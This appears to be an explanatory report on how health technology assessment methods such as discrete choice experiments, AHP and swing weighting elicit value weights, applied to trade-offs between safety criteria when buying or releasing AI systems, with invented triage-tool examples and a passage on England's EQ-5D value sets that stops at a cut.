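# Eliciting stakeholder weights for AI safety trade-offs: what health technology assessment can and cannot offer

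## What is a value weight, and where does an AI deployment need one?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the organised evaluation of a drug, device or service to inform decisions about its use or funding. Several countries began to set health priorities openly in the late 1980s and early 1990s (Angelis, Kanavos and Montibeller, *Resource allocation and priority setting in health care*, 2016). In 1999 Britain set up what is now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and local health commissioners must fund the technologies it recommends. International HTA organisations later agreed on a common definition (O'Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, *The new definition of health technology assessment*, 2020; HTA Glossary, *health technology assessment*). Under that definition, people from several disciplines use explicit methods to judge a technology's value, and may do so at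 various stages between its development and its retirement.

Funders use such assessments to decide what a public service or insurance scheme will cover. Regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks before they authorise it, and hospitals compare products before they buy. All of them have to judge options on several features at once, which assessors call criteria. *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making* (Thokala, Devlin and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from Thailand, where researchers helped the national health insurance office review its benefit package in 2009 and 2010. They rated 17 candidate interventions on five criteria: number of people with the disease, effectiveness, variation in medical practice, effect on household spending, and equity. Nine of the 17 went on to further assessment.

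Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) means scoring options on several criteria and combining the scores with explicit weights. Some committees only tabulate how each option performs on each criterion and then combine the results through discussion, which Thokala and colleagues count as a partial form of MCDA. These committees still trade one criterion against another when they decide, but they don't write down how much of one they would give up for the other.

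### Safety criteria for an AI system

A hospital that buys an AI system, or a company that releases one, faces the same kind of choice, because a change that improves the system in one respect often makes it worse in another. The main safety criteria are:

- missed harm: how often the system fails to flag a case that needed attention
- false alarms: how often it flags a case that did not
- reliability across groups: how far the error rate for the worst-served group exceeds the overall rate
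- explanation: how often a user can see and check the reason for an output
- human oversight: how many of the system's decisions a person reviews, with the power to overrule them
- privacy: how much personal data the system collects, keeps or exposes

HTA specialists have started to draw up their own lists. In 2022, a multidisciplinary team proposed the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) for medical imaging, with nine domains that include safety, economic aspects and patient aspects. *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* extends it to software that schedules surgery in Italy. In *OP08 Health Technology Assessments Of Artificial Intelligence*, Batten, Needham-Taylor and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of seven areas for Health Technology Wales, one of which covers gaps in the evidence for subgroups of patients. In *PD200 Implications Of The European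 Artificial Intelligence Act For Health Technology Assessment*, Di Bidino, Arbia and colleagues (2025) identify data quality, transparency, human oversight and accountability as the Act's main concerns. An assessor can use such lists to decide what to examine, but still needs to know how much of a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another.

To turn such a list into usable criteria, Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making*, a companion to the Thokala report, advise analysts to avoid counting the same thing twice and to keep asking participants why they care about each criterion. The answers can show whether explanation, for example, needs its own criterion. If a nurse wants reasons only to catch the software's mistakes, most of the benefit is already counted under missed harm, but a patient who thinks she is owed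 a reason whatever the error rate is describing a separate criterion.

### The additive model

Most MCDA in health care combines the criteria with a weighted sum:

V = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ(xᵢ)

V is an option's total score. The index i runs over the criteria, and Σ means "add up over all criteria". The symbol xᵢ is the option's measured performance on criterion i in ordinary units, such as missed emergencies per 1,000 patients. The value function vᵢ converts that performance into a score, usually from 0 at the worst level to 100 at the best, and the span between those levels is the range. The value weight wᵢ sets how much the full swing from worst to best on criterion i counts relative to the full swings on the other criteria. The weights add up to 1.

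The value function need not be a straight line. In an emergency call system example from the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, an improvement from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while one from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Only the differences between options' totals are meaningful, because zero marks the worst level in the range, which may still be quite safe. An option with a total of 60 is therefore not twice as good as one with 30.

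A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. People may refuse to accept this for some kinds of harm. A weighted sum also assumes that how much people care about a change on one criterion does not depend on the level of another, which analysts call preference independence. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign that this assumption may not hold is a participant who will not answer and says "it depends". Doctors might say this about clinical AI, since they may care a great deal about explanations from a tool that errs often but hardly at all about explanations from one that almost never does. Marsh and colleagues suggest merging the two dependent criteria into one, or multiplying scores where adding them fails.

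### Why a weight depends on a range

Thokala and colleagues compare weights to exchange rates. Scores on different criteria all represent value, as euros and dollars do, but they need converting before anyone can add them up. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a given loss on another. If the value functions are straight lines and Rᵢ is the width of the range on criterion i, one unit of improvement on that criterion adds 100·wᵢ/Rᵢ points to the total. One unit of criterion i is therefore worth (wᵢ/Rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ/Rⱼ) units of criterion j. Because this rate depends on the ranges as well as the weights, a statement such as "safety has a weight of 0.6" does not fix a trade-off without the range.

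The weight on a criterion depends partly on how much the options differ on it, whereas in ordinary speech people call safety important whatever the options are. British guidance on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family choosing a car. Although most buyers would give safety a high weight, the weight should be low if all the cars on the family's list have nearly the same safety record, because the choice between those cars hardly affects safety.

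Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how badly the sum can go wrong without that correction. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If these prices are stretched to fill a scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets a total of 7.0 and the most expensive gets 3.0, although the cheapest is worst or joint worst on everything except price. The buyer meant the 0.7 for price in general, but the sum applies it to a trivial $200 difference.

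People readily neglect the range when they set weights, which Keeney, quoted in Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), calls "the most common critical mistake". Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, asked people to weigh salary against holiday for a job. Baron reports that doubling the range of holiday days did not raise the importance people gave to holiday when they rated it directly. Methods that made them compare one range with another brought the weights closer to the required doubling, but not all the way. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both of the methods they tested. People show a related insensitivity to amounts when they judge safety. In a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips that Baron cites, people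 would pay only about 20 per cent more for a car safety device that cut injury risk by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000.

Because people adjust their weights so poorly, Monat would let them state importance in the way that comes naturally, and would run each scale from the worst level to the best that they can imagine or have known. This stops a $200 gap from deciding the purchase. But the ends of the scale still affect the exchange rate, so two buyers who imagine different worst cases will get different answers from the same stated weights. Marsh and colleagues favor fixed ranges when the same model will serve many decisions, and ranges drawn from the available options when the decision is made only once.

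### Two triage tools

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort arriving emergency patients by urgency. Several vendors have bid, and the choice is now between tools A and B. The hospital scores both tools on three criteria, using linear value functions that run from the worst to the best figure among all the bids. All the numbers here are invented.

| Criterion | Range, worst to best | Tool A | Tool B | A's score | B's score |
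|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies per 1,000 patients | 12 to 2 | 4 | 7 | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients | 400 to 100 | 310 | 160 | 30 | 80 |
| Alerts whose reason a nurse can check | 20% to 80% | 50% | 62% | 50 | 70 |

A first panel of staff gives the criteria weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, in the order of the table. Tool A's total is 0.60 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.15 × 50 = 63.0 and Tool B's is 60.5, so A ranks first. Each missed emergency avoided adds 100 × 0.60/10 = 6 points, and each false alarm avoided adds 100 × 0.25/300, or about 0.083, so the panel is treating one missed emergency as equal to 72 false alarms.

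A second panel, with more of the nurses who have to answer the alarms, chooses weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Tool A now scores 59.0 and tool B 63.0. The software is the same, but the order reverses because the new weights lower the rate to 50 false alarms for one missed emergency. A smaller change would also reverse it. If the first panel's other two weights keep their proportions, B overtakes A once the weight on missed emergencies falls below about 0.56.

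Under the first panel's weights, a late bid can change which tool the hospital buys, even if the weights and both original tools stay the same. Suppose the new tool misses 22 emergencies per 1,000 patients. Nobody would buy it, but it is now the worst bid, so the analyst stretches the range for missed emergencies to run from 22 to 2. On the new scale, tool A scores 90 and tool B scores 75. The totals become 69.0 for A and 75.5 for B, so the hospital buys B. The weight of 0.60 now covers a range of 20 missed emergencies instead of 10, so each one counts for half as much, and the trade-off rate falls from 72 false alarms per missed emergency to 36.

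The analyst can correct this by increasing the weight in proportion to the range. Doubling 0.60 to 1.20 and then scaling all three weights down to sum to 1 again gives roughly 0.75, 0.16 and 0.09. Tool A leads again, by 76.9 to 75.3, and a missed emergency is again worth 72 false alarms. An analyst who knows the rule can do this in a minute, but a panel that never saw the ranges cannot know that the correction is needed.

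### Weights that nobody chose

Many AI deployments already contain exchange rates of this kind, though nobody was asked for them. For example, software that estimates each patient's risk of deterioration alerts staff when that risk exceeds a threshold. If the hospital sets the threshold at 2 per cent and the estimates are accurate, it accepts 49 false alarms for each true one among patients right at the threshold.

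Developers also set weights when they write a grading rubric, which lists what a good answer should do and how many points each item earns. Suppose a rubric for a medical chatbot awards 10 points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, 5 for plain wording and 5 for a kind tone. The rubric's author has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a clear, kind answer that leaves out the ambulance should score the same as a blunt, muddled one that tells the user to call it.

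The third place is a composite score, a single number made by adding weighted criterion scores. A benchmark publisher might average a model's results on tests of accuracy, bias and privacy. Equal weights are also a value judgement, because they make the full range of one test worth exactly as much as the full range of another. If the publisher also rescales every test so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, adding one weak model can change the order of the leaders, just as the late bid did in the hospital. The choice of weights has affected composite scores in health services too. *A Multi-Criteria Approach to Assess the Performance* rebuilt an index of Brazil's public health system with weights that specialists had set by comparing ranges. When the index's original weights were put into the same model, São José do Rio Preto came only fourth, and the overall results differed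 considerably.

### Accurate weights and legitimate weights

People who object to a set of weights may be making either of two complaints. One is that the weights are inaccurate, meaning that they do not match the trade-offs that the people behind them would accept. The first panel's weights equate one missed emergency with 72 false alarms, and they are accurate if the panel's members stand by that figure once they see it. Marsh and colleagues recommend checks of this sort, such as reporting the implied trade-offs back to participants or repeating the questions, but they add that there is little experience with validating an MCDA. The existing results are mildly encouraging. Baron describes earlier work in which he and his colleagues showed people inconsistencies in their judgements of health states and had them resolve these. The participants raised no serious objections, and different ways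 of measuring the same values then agreed more often.

The other complaint is that the weights came from people who were not entitled to set them. Weights are legitimate when the people who must live with the resulting decisions have good reason to accept the authority of whoever set them. Thokala and colleagues call the choice of whose preferences to use a normative one, and note that it may change the outcome. It does in the triage example, where the two panels choose different tools even though both may have reported their values perfectly. The patients whose emergencies the software will miss sat on neither panel. A better questionnaire would not settle which panel the hospital should follow. Legitimate weights can also be inaccurate. A hospital board that is entitled to decide may take its weights from a form that asks how important safety is on a scale from 1 to 10, without specifying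 the range of safety outcomes, and buy a tool that its own members would have turned down.

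## How are weights drawn from people's choices and judgements?

HTA researchers have several ways to collect weights besides a form that asks how important safety is without giving a range. In what Thokala and colleagues call a compositional method, people judge the criteria separately or in pairs, and an analyst combines their answers into weights. In a decompositional method, people choose between complete options, and the analyst infers the weights from their choices. Researchers can also change one feature of an option step by step until the respondent stops preferring it.

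### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), people choose repeatedly between described options, and an analyst statistically estimates the weights from their choices. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a DCE with 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. Each screen described two hypothetical glucose monitors on seven criteria. Respondents picked one, then said whether they preferred it to the ordinary fingerprick test. Each person made 12 such choices from a pool of 36, which the researchers designed with software so they could separate the effects of the criteria.

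Analysts interpret the answers with random utility theory. It assumes that an option's utility to a person is U = V + ε, where V is the sum of the values of the option's described features and ε covers everything the researcher can't see, such as inattention or a feature the survey left out. People choose the option with the higher U. If ε follows a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability that someone chooses A over B is

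P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

The probability is one half when the two V's are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's V rises further above the other. A computer then searches for the coefficients, one for each level of each criterion, that make the observed choices most probable. Whichello and colleagues used a version called the mixed logit, which lets coefficients vary from person to person. The table gives the average coefficients. Zero is the average of a criterion's levels, so a level with a negative coefficient is worse than average for that criterion. The last two columns are calculated from the coefficients.

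| Criterion | Worst to best level | Coefficients | Spread | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | €250 to €25 | −1.925 to 1.728 | 3.653 | 52.8% |
| Precision | off by 0.6 mmol/L to as accurate as fingerpricking | −0.527 to 0.484 | 1.011 | 14.6% |
| Chance of skin irritation | 35% to 5% | −0.334 to 0.425 | 0.759 | 11.0% |
| Fingerpricks per day | 2 to 0 | −0.313 to 0.313 | 0.626 | 9.0% |
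| Effort to check | moderate to low | −0.165 to 0.165 | 0.330 | 4.8% |
| Alarm | no to yes | −0.151 to 0.151 | 0.302 | 4.4% |
| Glucose information | current level only to trend line | −0.133 to 0.111 | 0.244 | 3.5% |

If two monitors differ only in accuracy, with one as accurate as a fingerprick and the other possibly off by 0.6 mmol/L, their V's differ by 1.011. A person with average coefficients would then choose the more accurate one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.011)), or about 73 per cent.

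The same coefficients show how much money the gain in accuracy is worth to patients. Raising the monthly cost across its full €225 range lowered utility by 3.653, or about 0.016 per euro. At that average rate, the gain in accuracy is worth roughly €62 a month. But utility did not fall evenly as cost rose. A rise from €25 to €100 lowered it by 1.403, while a rise from €100 to €175 lowered it by only 0.453. If utility changes linearly between the tested prices, a patient who now pays €25 would pay about €54 more for the gain in accuracy, and one who now pays €100 would pay about €98 more.

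A criterion's relative importance is its spread divided by the sum of all the spreads. Like any other weight, it depends on the range of levels in the survey. If the most expensive monitor had cost €100 and the coefficients had stayed the same, the relative importance of cost would have been 30 per cent instead of 53 per cent, even though people's preferences about money would not have changed.

A DCE assumes that respondents weigh all the criteria against each other. If someone always picks the cheapest option, their choices show that price comes first, but not how much more they would pay for an improvement on another criterion. In the diabetes study, only 19 people always chose the option that was best on a single criterion. *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* (Whitty, Walker and colleagues, 2014) asked 24 adults to say their thoughts aloud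 while they chose, and found clear evidence that they traded several criteria in a DCE. The standard model also assumes preference independence, which the analyst can test in a DCE. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) designed its choices to test whether the value of longer survival depended on the risk of side effects.

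This flexibility requires money and respondents. Researchers need specialist help with the design and the statistics, and usually a pilot study, which took 99 people in the diabetes project. A common rule of thumb for the minimum sample, Orme's formula, is N > 500c/(ta), where c is the largest number of levels on any criterion, t the number of choices per person and a the number of options per choice. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Discrete Choice Experiment and Best-Worst Scaling*, had three levels, nine choices and two options, which gives a minimum of 84, but they planned for 300. A hospital that wanted separate weights for nurses, doctors and patients would need an adequate sample of each.

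### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed, respondents compare criteria two at a time. They say which one is more important and by how much, from 1 for equally important to 9 for extremely more important. Suppose a nurse is helping to choose the triage software. She rates missed emergencies 3 times as important as false alarms, false alarms 3 times as important as reasons she can check, and missed emergencies 5 times as important as those reasons. The analyst enters the answers in a matrix, with the reciprocals below the diagonal:

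| | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Checkable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Checkable reasons | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If missed emergencies count 3 times as much as false alarms, and false alarms 3 times as much as reasons, missed emergencies should count 9 times as much as reasons, but she said 5. No set of weights reproduces all three judgements, so the analyst uses a compromise, the principal eigenvector of the matrix. This is the set of weights w for which A·w = λ_max·w, where A is the matrix and λ_max its largest eigenvalue. The analyst can find it by starting from any positive weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling them to add up to 1, and repeating until they stop changing. The resulting weights are 0.64 for missed emergencies, 0.26 for false alarms and 0.10 for reasons.

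The eigenvalue also measures how inconsistent the answers are. For n criteria, λ_max equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The nurse's is 3.039. The consistency index is (λ_max − n)/(n − 1), which comes to 0.019. Dividing this by the average index of randomly filled matrices, about 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. By convention, analysts accept ratios up to 0.10. If the nurse had made the answers circular by rating reasons 3 times as important as missed emergencies, the ratio would have been 1.15 and all three weights would have been equal. The ratio detects only contradictions, so someone who misunderstands every question in the same way can still get a ratio of 0.

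AHP assumes that people can judge ratios of importance, and that the criteria are independent enough for their scores to be added. Comparing every pair of n criteria takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so three criteria need 3 and 14 need 91. Analysts often sort long lists into groups, so that people compare the criteria within each group and then compare the groups. Samples can be very small. According to Thokala and colleagues, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care held one AHP workshop with 12 patients and another with 7 health professionals to weigh the outcomes of antidepressant treatment. They also describe an American study of bowel cancer screening in which 484 people used AHP. Of these, 91 per cent found the process easy to follow and 85 per cent found the comparisons easy to make.

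After collecting people's answers, the analyst must still make choices, such as how much inconsistency to tolerate and how to combine several people's judgements. Researchers have no agreed standard for making these choices. Schmidt, Babac and colleagues (2016) set out to test how much these choices affect the resulting priorities in *Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process in comparison with Best-Worst-Scaling*.

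### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, respondents see a list of improvements, each from the worst level of a criterion to the best. They rank the improvements, give the top one 100 points, and score the others relative to it. With the triage software, the nurse would see missed emergencies falling from 12 to 2 per 1,000 patients, false alarms falling from 400 to 100, and the share of alerts with checkable reasons rising from 20 to 80 per cent. If she gives these improvements 100, 50 and 25 points, dividing each score by the total of 175 gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. One missed emergency is then worth (100/10) ÷ (50/300) = 60 false alarms.

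Analysts who trust the ranking more than the points can convert ranks into weights with the rank order centroid formula, wᵢ = (1/n)·(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n), which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for any three criteria. Respondents only have to rank the improvements, but two people with the same ranking get the same weights even if one finds the top two almost equal and the other thinks the first matters ten times more.

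Swing weighting relies on people reading the ranges and being able to put a number on their preferences. It needs no experimental design and gives each respondent's weights directly, so it suits small groups, such as patients with a rare disease. It can also be used with large samples, and *Public Preferences for Lung Cancer Screening Policies* used it with 1,034 Dutch respondents. The diabetes patients, who did both tasks, found swing weighting harder than a DCE, although researchers have long thought it easier to answer. On a scale where 6 was easiest, they gave the DCE 4.71 for ease of understanding and swing weighting 3.85, and 165 people dropped out during swing weighting, compared with 101 during the DCE. The lung cancer patients whom Veldwijk and colleagues surveyed found the two about equally easy. Swing weighting was designed for a meeting with a trained facilitator, and both surveys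 put it online without one, which may explain some of the difficulty.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, respondents see a short list and pick the best and worst items, or the most and least important. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) found 53 uses of the method in health. In the simplest version, called the object case, the items are the criteria themselves. Suppose missed emergencies appear 500 times across the lists shown to a group of nurses, who mark them as most important 300 times and least important 25 times. The score is (300 − 25)/500 = 0.55. If false alarms also appear 500 times, and are marked most important 110 times and least important 160 times, they score −0.10. The scores rank the criteria, and analysts can fit a logit model to the same choices to get weights.

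Chen and colleagues used the profile case, in which respondents choose among the features of one described option. They surveyed 330 women with infertility in China. Each screen described one treatment by its live birth rate, pregnancy rate, complications for mother and baby, cost, and the patient's part in decisions, and the women picked its best and worst features. Each feature had a stated level, such as a live birth rate of 55 per cent, so the women were judging something definite. The object case states no levels, so respondents have to imagine the range themselves.

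Both versions assume that people can spot extremes more reliably than they can rate everything in between. But a respondent who calls the live birth rate the best feature of a treatment gives up nothing to get it, so the analyst has to infer how much of one feature people would trade for another without having seen them make that trade. There is no agreed rule for sample size, and Chen and colleagues used the one for DCEs.

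### The threshold technique

Researchers who need only one rate of exchange can look for it directly with the threshold technique. Respondents choose between two options, and the researcher worsens one feature of the preferred option until they switch. *Different diseases, different needs* describes using the technique to find the highest risk from gene therapy that people with rare metabolic diseases would accept in return for its benefits.

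For the triage software, the nurse might start with a tool that misses 7 emergencies and raises 160 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The alternative misses 4. She prefers the alternative if it raises 250 false alarms, rejects it at 400, prefers it at 325 and rejects it at 360. Her limit is therefore between 165 and 200 extra false alarms for three fewer missed emergencies, or between 55 and 67 for each one. Because her answers give a range rather than an exact figure, analysts estimate the group's average with interval regression.

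The technique assumes that respondents hold everything else constant and, where the varied feature is a risk, understand small changes in probability. The first figure they see may also pull their answers towards it. A single series takes only a few questions, but each additional trade-off needs its own series. A study of liver cancer treatment, *Risk thresholds for patients to switch between daily tablets and biweekly infusions*, used questions on seven side effects. In a newer variant, *Multidimensional Thresholding for Individual-Level Preference Elicitation*, respondents first rank the swings and then answer a planned series of trade-off questions, from which the analyst computes a full set of weights.

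### Time trade-off and standard gamble

Health economists use two related methods to value whole states of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. In the time trade-off, the respondent compares a longer life in poor health with a shorter one in full health. If she is indifferent between 10 years with a certain disability and 7 years in full health, the value v of life with the disability satisfies 10·v = 7·1, so v = 0.7.

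In the standard gamble, a respondent chooses between living with a disability for certain and accepting a treatment that restores full health with probability p and kills her at once with probability 1 − p. The researcher varies p until she has no preference between the two. If full health is valued at 1 and death at 0, the value of the disability then equals the expected value of the gamble, p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p. If she would accept a 15 per cent risk of death but no more, the value is 0.85.

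The same person can easily give different answers to the time trade-off and the standard gamble. The time trade-off assumes that a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. Someone who cares less about distant years gives them up more readily, which lowers the measured value of life with the disability. The standard gamble assumes that people judge risks by their expected value. Someone who dreads any chance of immediate death will accept little risk, which raises the measured value. A respondent who refuses on principle to trade away life gets a value of 1 from either method, as if the disability did no harm. A hospital can use these methods to measure how bad the consequences of a missed emergency are, but they do not fit criteria such as privacy or explanation, which are not states of health.

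Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, asked 123 people in Germany to try the standard gamble, the time trade-off, best-worst scaling, dividing 100 points between criteria, and PAPRIKA, a commercial method in which people choose between options that differ on just two criteria at a time. Participants rated whether each method had let them express which treatment they preferred, giving PAPRIKA 4.0 out of 5, the standard gamble 3.6, the time trade-off 3.5, dividing points 3.3 and best-worst scaling 3.1. They found dividing points and best-worst scaling the least complex, but were less satisfied with them than with the other three. Most participants had a university degree, and their ratings don't show whether the methods are accurate.

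### Do the methods agree?

If all these methods measured the same values, a hospital could use the easiest one. *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 60 students in the Netherlands and Canada. The students imagined they were policy makers deciding which health innovations to fund, and weighted 14 criteria from a published framework, including disease severity, safety and cost-effectiveness. All the students rated the criteria on a five-point scale. Each group of 15 then did a different second task: ranking followed by point allocation, pairwise comparison as in AHP, best-worst scaling, or the same five-point scale with the criteria sorted into categories. The researchers used each set of weights to compute the total value of a treatment that an earlier study had scored on all 14 criteria.

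The group averages hardly differed between techniques. The treatment's value was 45 to 47 per cent of the maximum with every technique, and the average weights from the five-point scale correlated with those from the other techniques at 0.71 to 0.97. The choice of technique mattered more for individuals. The correlation between the same student's weights from two techniques was only 0.43 to 0.66. Across students, the treatment's value ranged from 38 to 59 per cent of the maximum with pairwise comparison, but only from 43 to 47 per cent with best-worst scaling.

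The reassuring part of this result is weaker than it looks. With 14 criteria, the average weight is about 0.07, so moderate changes in several weights tend to cancel out in the total. The study also scored only one treatment, so it could not show whether a different technique would have changed which of two treatments came first, as happened with the triage tools. In every task, the students judged the importance of the criteria in general, without seeing ranges, so the techniques could agree with each other because they share this flaw.

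Later studies compared methods that differ more, and found large gaps even between average weights. Veldwijk and colleagues gave 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium a DCE and a swing weighting task with the same five criteria and the same ranges. Five-year survival received the most weight with both methods, but its share of the total was 59 to 63 per cent in the DCE and 31 to 33 per cent in swing weighting. Agreement between individual patients' rankings was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.55 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement).

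Whichello and colleagues found the same pattern in a more extreme form. The most important criterion counted 14.9 times as much as the least important in the DCE, but 1.4 times as much in swing weighting, where all seven weights were between 0.12 and 0.17. If every euro counts the same, the swing weights of 0.17 for cost and 0.16 for precision make full accuracy worth about €212 a month, more than three times the €62 from the DCE. A health service deciding what to pay for a more accurate monitor could therefore reach opposite decisions with the same patients, depending on which method it used.

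The most likely reason is that respondents in both studies could give 90 points to one improvement without taking any away from another. More than half of the diabetes patients gave at least two criteria the same number. When Veldwijk and colleagues later asked 14 of their patients to divide a fixed 100 points instead, the weights moved closer to those from the DCE. But 14 people are too few to settle the matter, and the weights in the diabetes study stayed nearly flat even when the researchers used only the rankings. The DCE may also have inflated the weights of its top two criteria, precision and cost, because it always listed precision first and cost last, and people may have skimmed the middle of the screen. Both teams prefer the DCE based on their evidence, but neither had a true set of weights to check it against.

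Methods that make people give something up produce more similar results, at least on average. *Means Can Be Deceiving* (Sutphin, Wallace and Reed, 2025) compared a DCE with the threshold technique among 249 people. Both methods measured how much extra risk of dying within five years people would accept for a device that made a repeat procedure on their blocked arteries less likely. The average maximum was 13.0 per cent with the DCE and 13.8 per cent with the threshold technique. Yet for 48.2 per cent of respondents, the two results differed by more than two percentage points.

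In *Two Methods, One Story* (2024), 350 clinicians completed a discrete choice experiment (DCE) and multidimensional thresholding on treatment after a brain haemorrhage. None of the four weights differed significantly between the methods, though the median weight for the main criterion was 0.48 with one and 0.40 with the other. The two sets of weights led to the same treatment recommendation in 82.3 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the average results of their DCE and their best-worst scaling. Cost ranked fifth in importance in the DCE and fourth in best-worst scaling.

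A survey of several hundred people can therefore indicate which criteria matter most to them on average and, with less confidence, how much of one criterion they would trade for another. In a hospital panel of seven, individual errors may not cancel out, so the weights could depend as much on the technique as on the members' values. The panel can guard against this by using two methods and comparing the resulting decisions.

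### The dispute over "importance"

AHP is the most criticised method and also one of the most popular. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* found that it was the most common weighting method, used in 38.6 per cent of studies. *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context* counted six studies that used AHP and one that used swing weighting. But AHP is not among the five methods that PREFER, a European project on patient preferences, identified as most likely to meet decision makers' needs. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* lists these as the DCE, two forms of best-worst scaling, the threshold technique and swing weighting.

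Critics object that AHP asks how much more important one criterion is than another without specifying the amounts being compared. The nurse who rated missed emergencies 3 times as important as false alarms did not say how many of either she had in mind. Her AHP weights make one missed emergency worth 74 false alarms with the hospital's original ranges, and 37 after the late bid widened one range. She may have meant 74, 37 or neither, and the analyst cannot tell which from her answers or from the consistency ratio, which is 0.03 in both cases.

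Saaty and others who defend AHP reply that people compare criteria for a particular decision, usually with the options in front of them, so they already have a rough idea of how much the options differ on each criterion. This is plausible for a workshop where a facilitator has just presented the bids, but much less so for a survey of patients who have never seen the products. Even in a workshop, two members may have different ranges in mind without noticing.

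Defenders also argue that critics judge AHP by the rules of another theory. Swing weights need a range because they multiply scores that run from worst to best. In standard AHP, people also compare the options in pairs, saying how many times better one is than another on each criterion, so the scores are ratios with no worst level to refer to. The weights then don't strictly need a range, but they still need a reference amount. The options' scores on each criterion add up to 1, so a criterion's weight refers to the combined performance of all the options on that criterion. Respondents who don't know that performance can't give the judgement that the formula requires.

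Because the scores add up to 1, adding a new option can also reverse the order of the existing ones. Saaty considered some reversals legitimate, since people also change their minds when a new option appears. A variant of AHP instead divides each score by the best option's score, which stops a weak option added later from changing the order of the others. It does not make the meaning of "importance" any clearer to the person answering.

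AHP's main practical advantage is that small groups can use it and most people find it easy. An analyst can keep that advantage and meet most of the criticism by including the ranges in the question. The analyst asks which is the bigger improvement, cutting missed emergencies from 12 to 2 or cutting false alarms from 400 to 100, and how many times bigger it is, rather than asking whether missed emergencies are more important than false alarms. AHP then becomes a form of swing weighting done in pairs, with a consistency check that ordinary swing weighting lacks.

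## How much authority do elicited weights have in health decisions?

Health agencies have given elicited weights very different amounts of authority. In England, companies that want the health service to fund a new medicine must value its effects using one official set of weights, which researchers derived from interviews with the public. Other agencies have used weights only to help a committee rank diseases, or as one item in a regulator's file.

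### Public values for states of health

England's official numbers are for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which patients describe their health in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original EQ-5D-3L has three possible answers per dimension, which makes 243 health states, and the newer EQ-5D-5L has five, which makes 3,125. A formula called a value set converts each state into a number, with 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative numbers for states that people consider worse than being dead. Members of the public, not the patients, value the states, mainly in time trade-off interviews. The formula starts at 1 and subtracts an amount, the value weight, for each problem.

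Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying the value of a health state by the years a patient spends in it. Suppose a patient would live for ten years at 0.60 with existing care, or for ten years at 0.70 with a new drug. Ignoring discounting of future years, the drug gains her 10 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 1 QALY. If it costs £24,000 more than existing care, the cost per QALY gained is £24,000. NICE compares this figure with a threshold, which it recently raised to between £25,000 and £35,000, so the drug looks like good value. If the public had valued the worse state at 0.65, the drug would gain half a QALY at the same price, or £48,000 per QALY, and NICE would probably turn it down.

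According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the values must come from a representative sample of the UK public who chose between health states. The same values apply to medical devices, diagnostics and digital products if NICE assesses them in QALYs. A committee can accept other evidence when the EQ-5D suits a condition poorly. It also uses its own judgement in the final decision, but nobody asks its members how bad they think pain is compared with anxiety.

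### The dispute over the 2018 values

Because so many decisions depend on one value set, replacing it is contentious. The 3L values came from interviews in the early 1990s. In 2018 researchers published 5L values for England, based on interviews with 996 people, who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices. The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent check, and *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) reported the results.

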